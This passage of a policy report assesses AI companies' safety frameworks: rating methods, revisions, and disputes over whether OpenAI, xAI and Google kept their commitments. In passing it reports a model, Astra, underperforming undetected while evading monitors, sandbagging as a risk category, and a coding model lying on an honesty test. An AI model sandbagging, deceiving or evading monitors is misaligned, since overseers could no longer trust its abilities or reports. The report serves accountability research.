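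A pause may prevent almost no misuse, because attackers can switch to the rival's model. But the rival's carelessness doesn't make Larkfield's own model any less likely to escape control, so the argument about rivals is much stronger for misuse than for misalignment. The duty to delay in Version 3.0 doesn't distinguish between the two.

### The argument against it

Critics of revisable promises argue that a company needs a promise most when competition tempts it to cut corners, and that a promise it can relax because of competition won't restrain it then.

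The first step is mostly right, though competition isn't the only reason a company neglects safety. Poor communication contributed to the Hugging Face attack, and a promise with an exception for competition could still help with such failures. The second step fits version 3.0 closely. Suppose five companies adopt Anthropic's wording and are all about to build highly capable models. If four can make a strong safety argument and the fifth cannot, none of the four has to delay. Anthropic hopes that its promise to match safe competitors will encourage them to prove their safety, but this works only if every close competitor does so.

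A company can also rewrite a promise when it is about to become costly, and the dates of some of Anthropic's revisions are suggestive:

- In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new version extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed work.
- In May 2025, the month in which it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the threats in question did not depend on them.
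- On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior AI researcher, a threshold in version 2.2. Two weeks later it replaced the policy.

The first two changes loosened the rules they amended. The third is less clear. The main worry behind that threshold was sabotage by Anthropic's models, and Anthropic kept the duty to analyse it but moved that duty into the Risk Reports. None of the three changes proves a bad motive. A company usually discovers a rule's flaws when it first tries to apply it, so honest and self-serving revisions tend to come at the same time. Suspicion therefore has to rest on the content of the revision and the reasons for it.

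*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, defends the rewrite on different grounds. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but warns that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. This defence assumes that Anthropic would have broken the old promise, and Anthropic's own experience is partly evidence against that. Anthropic says that ASL-3 proved feasible at reasonable cost and that the early policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards. The policy did so by making safeguards a condition of training and launching models. Anthropic wants the Roadmap to create the same pressure, but missing a Roadmap goal does not stop a launch.

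On balance, the argument for flexibility justifies a narrow rival clause for misuse, with conditions at least as strict as OpenAI's, but it doesn't justify dropping the general duty to pause when a company can't control its own model. It also supports regulation at least as well as it supports looser promises, since a rule that binds every developer removes the fear of falling behind. Anthropic agrees that outside bodies should ideally judge every frontier developer's safety arguments. Its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

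### What a reader can still hold a company to

A revision does not change which rules applied to earlier decisions, so an outsider can still judge each decision by the text in force that day if the old versions remain available. Anthropic keeps every version since 2023 on its website, along with a log of changes that gives dates and reasons. It also publishes marked-up comparisons for several small revisions, but lists none for version 3.0, the largest rewrite. The policy's own change log covers that version in two sentences and links to the announcement.

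Anthropic may now give less notice of changes to its framework. Under version 2.2, it had to publish a change before it took effect. Since version 3.0, it may publish "prior to or on" the effective date, so staff, customers and critics may get no chance to object beforehand. The Seoul commitments call for a public explanation of changes but set no notice period. California law now requires large developers to publish their changes.

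At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust can appoint four of the seven directors but has no veto over the policy. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and legal experts told NPR that commercial pressure could impair its judgment on decisions such as delaying a risky model (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). The seven co-founders, who each hold a stake worth more than $20 billion, can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them.

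Readers can later check a company's conduct against the reasons it gave for changing its framework. Anthropic justified version 3.0 of its policy by the danger of pausing alone while careless rivals moved ahead. If it released a dangerous model while it was clearly in the lead, or while its rivals were safer, readers could point out that this reason did not apply. Risk Reports help with such checks because they must cover missed Roadmap goals and changes in safeguards. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

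Readers can check roadmap goals more exactly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of a goal to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as outside bounty hunters combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. Readers can see that Anthropic did not weaken the goal, but Anthropic ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

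## Coverage: what the written commitments reach

Coverage depends on which companies have a framework, which risks it covers, which stages of a model's life it governs, and how precisely it binds the company. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, compared twelve frameworks. Only Google DeepMind's covered all four of the main risks included in the comparison, but it also had one of the three lowest scores for governance, partly because the company did not say which people or committees would make the decisions.

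### Which companies have a framework

None of the twelve frameworks on METR's list comes from a company based in China or the European Union. According to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, seventeen Chinese companies have signed commitments to develop frameworks. Stelling and colleagues could not find a published framework from any of the seventeen. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments.

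The number of frameworks is a poor guide to how much of the frontier they cover. The Future of Life Institute chose nine companies for its latest AI Safety Index, mainly because they had built the most capable models and were still investing in new ones. Only five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) are also on METR's list. The other four, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, offer capable models without a full framework. Seven companies on METR's list, including Cohere and Naver, are not in the Index.

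A company without a framework still has to obey the law. China has national laws, local regulations and technical standards for AI, and the institute summarized them for its reviewers so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by Western habits of self-regulation. The reviewers were not persuaded that these rules were enough. In its advice to the three Chinese companies, the institute calls leaving everything to the government "complete passivity" towards the risks of highly advanced AI.

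### How SaferAI turns a document into a score

The 54% ceiling and the median of about 18% come from SaferAI's study, in a later edition with "Providers" in place of "Companies" in the title. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks in force in October 2025 on 65 criteria, which they took from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

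- Risk identification: whether the company lists the known risks, searches for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: whether it states how much risk it will accept and turns that into measurable thresholds for capabilities and safeguards.
- Risk treatment: whether it describes its safeguards, tests them and keeps checking that they work.
- Risk governance: whether it explains who decides, who can challenge the decision, who audits the process and what the public will learn.

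A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, and 25% if it partially addresses it. The higher scores are 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Firm commitments earn more than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
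|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
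| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Ceiling | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

One item from Google DeepMind's framework shows how the scores add up. It got 10% on "tone from the top", which is about whether leaders commit themselves to managing risk. Suppose that this criterion makes up 10% of the governance dimension (an invented weight). It then adds

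10% × 10% = 1 point

to the governance score. Governance is a quarter of the total, so the item adds only a quarter of a point to the overall score. Google DeepMind's whole governance score of 12% adds 3 points to its 20%. If Google DeepMind raised its governance score to the ceiling of 75% and changed nothing else, its overall score would be about 36%, the highest in the table.

Stelling and colleagues calculated the ceiling by taking the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company could reach that ceiling by combining, for instance, Anthropic's testing schedule, OpenAI's advisory group, G42's yearly external audits and NVIDIA's regular safety drills. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues place at the frontier.

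The ceiling suggests that much better frameworks are possible today, but it may be somewhat too high. It combines the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so an overly generous score for one company raises it, while an overly harsh one usually has no effect. Stelling and colleagues also point out that companies with weaker models may promise more because they are under less pressure to follow through. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place also calls for some caution.

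### Which risks the frameworks cover

Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four of these risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, including automated AI research. Google DeepMind covered all of them, but OpenAI scored higher on this criterion (63% against 43%) because it divided loss of control into more specific dangers, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

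Few companies explain why they leave a risk out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for this. Cohere says it excludes nuclear risks and self-replication because research on them is immature and often lacks a clear theory of how the harm would happen. Immature research makes the size of these risks uncertain, but it does little to show that they are small.

The largest gap is in finding risks that nobody has listed yet. No company scored above 10% for a process to find new kinds of risk before release. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated workstream for new categories of risk and acknowledged that its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Such a search might have drawn attention to the danger of many agents working together, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

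Covering a risk also means working out how it could lead to harm. Meta and xAI did this best, scoring 41% and 31%. xAI published five concrete steps through which AI could contribute to a biological or chemical weapon, so testers know what to measure at each step. No company published estimates of how likely or severe each of its scenarios is.

### Which stages they govern

The companies wrote most clearly about the decision to go ahead with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on having a defined procedure for development and deployment decisions, and six of those ten scored 75%. Their commitments are much weaker for the periods before and after that decision.

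Before release, a company needs to test often enough to notice when a model becomes dangerous. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy got 100% for this because it based the timing of tests on both time elapsed and increases in computing power. Naver got 90% for testing every three months, or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven companies scored 10% or less. No company scored above 50% for a commitment to halt development if its safeguards are inadequate.

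Nine companies scored 10% or less for having a structured way to look for new risks after release. Meta did best, with periodic workshops on possible threats and a promise to design new tests for the ones it finds. But Meta would add a newly discovered threat only if a model could carry it out from start to finish, so it might miss a model that helps a person with only the hardest step.

Safeguards against loss of control are the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. This weakness matters most during internal use, because filters designed to prevent misuse by customers don't help much when the model itself causes the problem. The Future of Life Institute credited Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment to its framework. The institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff adopt a model widely. OpenAI has since added such a review, but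 not to its framework.

### How precisely they bind

A threshold like "meaningful uplift" leaves the company to decide what counts as meaningful. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds. One exception is OpenAI's numerical Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it if it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

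Numerical standards for safeguards against misuse were rarer still, and no company scored above 10%. Stelling and colleagues give "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" as an example of a standard a company could set.

No company states the risk it will accept as a combination of severity and probability. xAI comes close on severity for misuse, with a limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Without a probability, a reader can't tell what the limit rules out. Suppose one company releases a model with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing such an attack, and another releases one with a one-in-a-hundred chance. Both could claim to be working to prevent the same outcome, although the second is taking 10,000 times the risk.

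Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, which made it possible to compare the wording.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside red teams test the safeguards | xAI "may" give outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | xAI notifies law enforcement immediately | xAI "may notify" law enforcement |
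| Google DeepMind | A model could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | A model could substantially speed up AI research compared with "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils review the safety measures | An "appropriate governance function" reviews them |
| Google DeepMind | Red teaming and new threat models lead to an updated safety case | The safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary" |

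xAI had also set specific capability thresholds in a draft. It removed them from the final version in August 2025, a month after it released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

Vaguer wording leaves outsiders less to check, but it doesn't prove that a company has become less careful. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company might improve its internal practice while simplifying the public text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends some flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

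### What later revisions do to the scores

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all replaced the versions of their frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. Anthropic scored 50% for its commitment to halt development and would probably score lower now that its duty to delay depends on competitors, but its new Risk Reports might raise its score for transparency. Meta would probably score higher on numerical safeguards because it now publishes illustrative figures for how often a model must respond safely. It has also dropped its "uniquely enable" condition, which Stelling and colleagues had criticised.

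According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute published its own index the same month. The index covers fewer companies with frameworks than the 2025 study, but it uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. By then Anthropic had published version 3.0 and three of its later revisions, and Google DeepMind and Meta had published their April texts.

### The AI Safety Index

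The institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. Its staff collect public documents, news reports and test results. In April they also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the survey.

Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China, then graded the companies. Each reviewer graded only the domains within their expertise, using a scale of absolute standards. They weighted the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

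| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | C- | F | F | D |
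| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Compared with the previous edition in December 2025, Meta rose from D to D+ and OpenAI fell from C+ to C. Small changes in letter grade mean little. A C+ requires a score of 2.3 on the institute's scale, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points. xAI's fall from D to F is also partly due to where the boundary lies, since its score of 0.65 was just below the 0.7 needed for a D-.

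The reviewers found weaknesses in the frameworks similar to those SaferAI's study found, including thresholds without numbers, audits that are not truly independent, and unclear authority to make decisions. They also judged that retreats from earlier pledges to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the index as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have a lasting replacement.

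The overall grade depends only partly on a company's written framework. If Mistral published a framework worth a B-, its overall score would rise by at most 0.45 points, to 0.78, which is still a D-. The other five domains include matters that frameworks mostly omit, such as user privacy, watermarks and military use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

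### Where the two ratings agree and differ

SaferAI and the institute rank the frameworks of the five companies they both assess in nearly the same order. Both put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. They differ only on third place, which SaferAI gives narrowly to Meta and the institute gives to Google DeepMind.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the institute took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI and drew on evidence SaferAI had collected. If SaferAI had overlooked an important subject, the institute would probably have overlooked it too. But the institute's own reviewers did all the grading, so the agreement still suggests that different experts with similar criteria reach similar judgements.

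Stelling and colleagues say they scored Meta higher than Google DeepMind because Meta's framework has more explicit threat scenarios and monitoring commitments, while Google DeepMind's wording leaves more to the company's discretion. Other ratings also count research and system cards, where Google DeepMind is stronger. The dates may also matter, since both companies revised their frameworks between the two assessments.

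On governance, the institute ranked three companies in the reverse of SaferAI's order. SaferAI gave xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. The institute gave xAI an F, Meta a D+ and Google DeepMind a C-. SaferAI counted only what was in the frameworks, and xAI had promised in its framework to protect whistleblowers. The institute looked at each company's legal structure and how it treats staff who raise concerns. It found that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

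### Whether scores reward disclosure

The most serious objection to these ratings is that they measure what a company publishes. Google DeepMind lost points when it replaced the names of three councils with a general phrase, even though the same councils may have continued the same work. Amazon got the highest score for protecting its models, 74%, after publishing nearly three pages of details such as encryption standards. A company with better security but a shorter description would have scored lower.

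Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may do more or less than it commits to in writing. They reply that they chose practices a company ought to document publicly, because a framework is meant to let others hold the company to account. This is a good defence of the score as a measure of coverage, but anyone who uses it to measure safety could overestimate or underestimate how safe a company is.

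The scoring also can't detect a badly chosen rule. Larkfield AI, the invented company with a filter for thirty pathogens, would earn credit for having a numerical threshold, even though anyone can get past its filter with a misspelling. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that identifying such rules would require internal documents and data on how well safeguards work.

The institute also uses its survey, news reports and independent benchmarks, which makes it less dependent on frameworks. But it acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and that it often can't tell poor safety from poor transparency. Some of its indicators are even less directly related to safety, such as those that give companies credit for answering the survey or for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company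 could reject that ban for considered reasons and still manage its own models carefully.

The Future of Life Institute openly says it wants to put "reputational pressure" on companies. That gives readers a reason to look at the evidence behind its grades, though it doesn't make the grades wrong.

### Whether the standards suit AI

SaferAI's criteria come from industries with decades of experience and accident records. A nuclear engineer can estimate how often a pump fails, but nobody has comparable data on AI systems that help design weapons, so a company could fairly argue that it can't state an honest probability of catastrophe. Similarly, Google DeepMind sets no limit on acceptable risk from misalignment because it regards its thresholds as exploratory.

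Stelling and colleagues reply that they deliberately set an aspirational standard, because investors and regulators may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They also argue that AI may need more caution than those industries, which could learn from terrible but limited accidents, because an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to learn.

The objection is partly valid for risk analysis, where even the ceiling is only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. The objection is much weaker for governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and airlines have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board committees, and AI companies could appoint them without new research. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% for internal audit.

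### Whether the weights decide the result

SaferAI's researchers chose the weight of each criterion, and different weights could change the ranking. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because it scores much higher on governance, one of the four dimensions scored. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. Google DeepMind would overtake Meta if risk treatment counted for a third. Both leads are too small to deserve much attention.

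The gap between the leading pair and the rest is more robust. Anthropic beats G42 in every dimension, so no weighting could put G42 ahead of it. OpenAI would fall behind G42 only if governance counted for more than about 81% of the total weight. The low overall scores are equally robust, because no company reached 50% in any dimension and so none could reach 50% overall under any weighting. Changing the weights of the criteria within a dimension could have a larger effect, but SaferAI publishes those weights and its reasons for every score, so a sceptic can recalculate the results.

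Nobody outside the institute can check the index in this way. Its reviewers choose their own weights within each domain so they can focus on what they consider most important, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers can reweight the six domains, but they can't tell whether one severe reviewer or one indicator accounts for a company's grade.

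## Adherence: have companies done what they wrote?

A company can have a good framework and not follow it. To show that it broke a promise, an outsider has to establish that:

1. the commitment had a definite meaning on the day of the decision,
2. the condition that triggers the duty had occurred, and
3. the company did not do what it had promised.

If an outsider is 80% sure of each of these three points, and the judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A complaint that is convincing at every step can therefore be about as likely to be wrong as right.

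Vague wording makes it impossible to prove either a breach or compliance. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company, promises "appropriate monitoring" of internal use once a model has "advanced" hacking ability. It records every session, and at the end of each month an engineer reads 1% of the records. A critic objects that an agent could do its damage weeks before anyone looked. Larkfield replies that its monitoring was appropriate and that the model wasn't advanced anyway. Both sides agree on the facts, so logs and test results can't show who is right. If Larkfield had instead promised to check every session within an hour once a model solved half of a named set of hacking tasks, anyone with the test score and the logs could tell whether it had kept its promise.

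Even when the wording is clear, the company usually decides whether a model has met the trigger. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, but outsiders would have had trouble telling if it had.

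### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, describes the company's first launch of a model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The new coding model had passed the indicative thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, which no earlier model had done. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out.

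The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of launching the model without misalignment safeguards that its own framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's denial in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

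The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For models at the High level in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misuse for external deployment and against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Long-range autonomy appears only in the neighbouring column, which describes the risks. There, OpenAI warns that a model that could get around the company's technical controls might, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

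| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty applies | The model is High in cybersecurity and staff use it on a large scale | The same, and the model also has long-range autonomy |
| Had this happened? | Yes, if internal use was large-scale | Unproven, because OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy |
| Did OpenAI show that it had adequate safeguards? | No | No |
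| Result | Probable breach | Neither breach nor compliance is provable |

OpenAI conceded in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and could be read the way the Midas Project read it. It said it had "recently realized" this and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

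The critics' reading is more natural, because the safeguards column already contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could easily have added another. But OpenAI's reading has more textual support than its critics allow. The column's heading refers to "risk-specific" safeguards, which suggests that each safeguard belongs to a risk in the neighbouring column, and the only risk there that involves misalignment depends on long-range autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that minimise the "associated risk", and a model without long-range autonomy would not pose that risk as OpenAI describes it.

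OpenAI's conduct is harder to defend, even on its own reading. It told Fortune that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that expert judgement within the company confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability. It assumed the model had High hacking ability because it couldn't rule this out, yet assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would have needed the extra safeguards under either reading.

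Outside evidence on the model's autonomy is mixed. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside test of the model's hacking ability, supports OpenAI's position. The model did not complete any of the long attack scenarios and often lost track of its plan between stages. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate a cyberattack from start to finish, an ability very close to the company's definition of long-range autonomy.

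What OpenAI did is less in doubt. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but the monitors reviewed sessions only afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment, though it believed the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment.

Even under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI might have been able to comply without building any new safeguards. Under its framework, one acceptable claim about a misaligned model is that the model can't carry out the harmful task alone, and OpenAI told Fortune much the same thing. It could have presented this claim and its evidence in a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group to examine. It would then have had to defend its proxy tests as sufficient, which may have been difficult.

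A breach is therefore likely but unproven. OpenAI benefited from wording it had written itself and clarified only when it launched the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release, and this criticism holds whichever reading is correct. Ten months later, OpenAI still does not seem to have published the clarification it promised for the framework.

California's Attorney General declined to confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, safety experts again questioned whether OpenAI was complying with its rules on misalignment (Fortune, 2026).

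### The missing risk assessments for Astra

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the complaint covered the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it uses to meet its legal duties. The framework describes risk tiers, but OpenAI had not published a tier for any of these models.

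The complaint is stronger for some risks than for others.

| Risk | Tiers in the May framework | Closest published rating for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | Critical, which OpenAI defines in almost the same words as Tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | High for biological and chemical weapons, which matches Tier 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined, because OpenAI's approach is still exploratory | None |
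| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | No direct equivalent |

Readers can infer the tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons from OpenAI's ratings under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had defined no tiers it could assign for harmful manipulation. The most serious gap is loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a separate category, though its AI self-improvement category covers part of it.

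In its May framework, OpenAI says it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when it launches a model. The launches clearly met that condition, but OpenAI did not expressly promise to publish tiers, and "details" is vague. OpenAI had published evidence relevant to loss of control, including the finding that Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. This finding bears directly on Tier 2, which describes a model that can reliably evade detection. OpenAI could argue that such findings are the promised details. A critic could reply that test results are not an assessment, because they leave readers to estimate the severity and probability themselves.

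OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and frameworks. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, and added that the newer document describes how its practices meet specific legal requirements. This explains why OpenAI used the older ratings, but it didn't say where to find an assessment of loss of control.

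The wording therefore does not support the charge that OpenAI had to publish tiers. The charge that it published no proper assessment of loss of control is stronger, but depends on what counts as "details". OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by adding a short table of tiers to each system card or explaining why it had not assigned them.

There appears to have been no public ruling on the complaint. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI was over the Hugging Face attack and alleged a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times.

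### Clearer rules at xAI and Google

xAI's framework contained a more definite rule. According to Gallagher, who gives the Midas Project's own account, the August 2025 version barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding.

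The number and the result are clear, so only the scope of the rule is in dispute. If Gallagher describes the rule accurately and the framework has no exception for coding models, this is the most convincing example of a breach among these cases. The rule's purpose also counts against xAI's defence. Gallagher argues that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do, than when it only answers questions.

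xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, for which Gallagher gives a score of 49%. She calls this an honesty rate but places it just below the limit, so it is presumably the rate of lying. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The model could satisfy the rule and still have a true rate of lying above 50%. A numerical rule makes adherence easy to check, but without a safety margin it can reward a company for landing just on the right side of the line.

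It is less clear whether Google followed its framework. The Midas Project reports that the framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later said that it had also done further safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the launch was safe.

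A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, users had access to a new frontier model for seven days while Google referred them to tests of the previous one. That would be a serious failure of transparency, but it would not prove that Google broke the rule as Gallagher quotes it, because the rule requires an evaluation and Google says it did one. Outsiders would need the dates and results of the additional tests to check this.

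### Late reports and self-reported lapses

The Deep Think case shows why the date of a system card matters. A card published a week after release can still help researchers, but outsiders cannot use it to object before the public gets access. It also does not show whether the company tested the model late or only published the results late. A rule that only requires a company to publish "details" at launch does not resolve this unless the report includes the test dates.

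Companies rarely announce that they have broken their own rules. In one of the few clear examples, Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished a set of tests three days late. It named the rule, the deadline and the delay, so its statement was enough to show that it had missed its commitment. The delay was minor, which probably made it easier to admit.

OpenAI disclosed less in its note in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. It said that its framework could appear to require safeguards it had not provided, and that its monitoring would not have met the relevant standard, but it did not admit a breach. Much of the Midas Project's complaint depends on these statements. If OpenAI had left them out, it would have been less transparent, and critics would have found it harder to accuse.

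The number of known breaches is therefore a poor measure of how well a company follows its framework. A company that reports every lapse will look worse than one that reports none. An outsider can partly correct for this by checking what each company has to disclose about its breaches. Anthropic's Risk Reports have to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards it previously described. In its May framework, OpenAI promises a plan to correct any failure to follow the EU Code, but doesn't promise to publish the failure or the plan.

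### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers an earlier set of promises. Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company uses outside red teams or reports the results of its safety tests, and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. A company got one point for an indicator if its own documents showed that it had met it, and zero if not.

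The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off date, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the later group scored lower simply because it needed more time.

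Scores also varied greatly between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking audio and visual content so that people can tell AI made it (content provenance) | 92% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The figure for provenance is somewhat inflated because eight of the sixteen companies did not make audio or visual models and so had nothing to mark. The other eight still averaged 84%, and many of them followed a shared industry standard for labelling content. On weight security, eleven of the sixteen scored zero and none scored above 67%.

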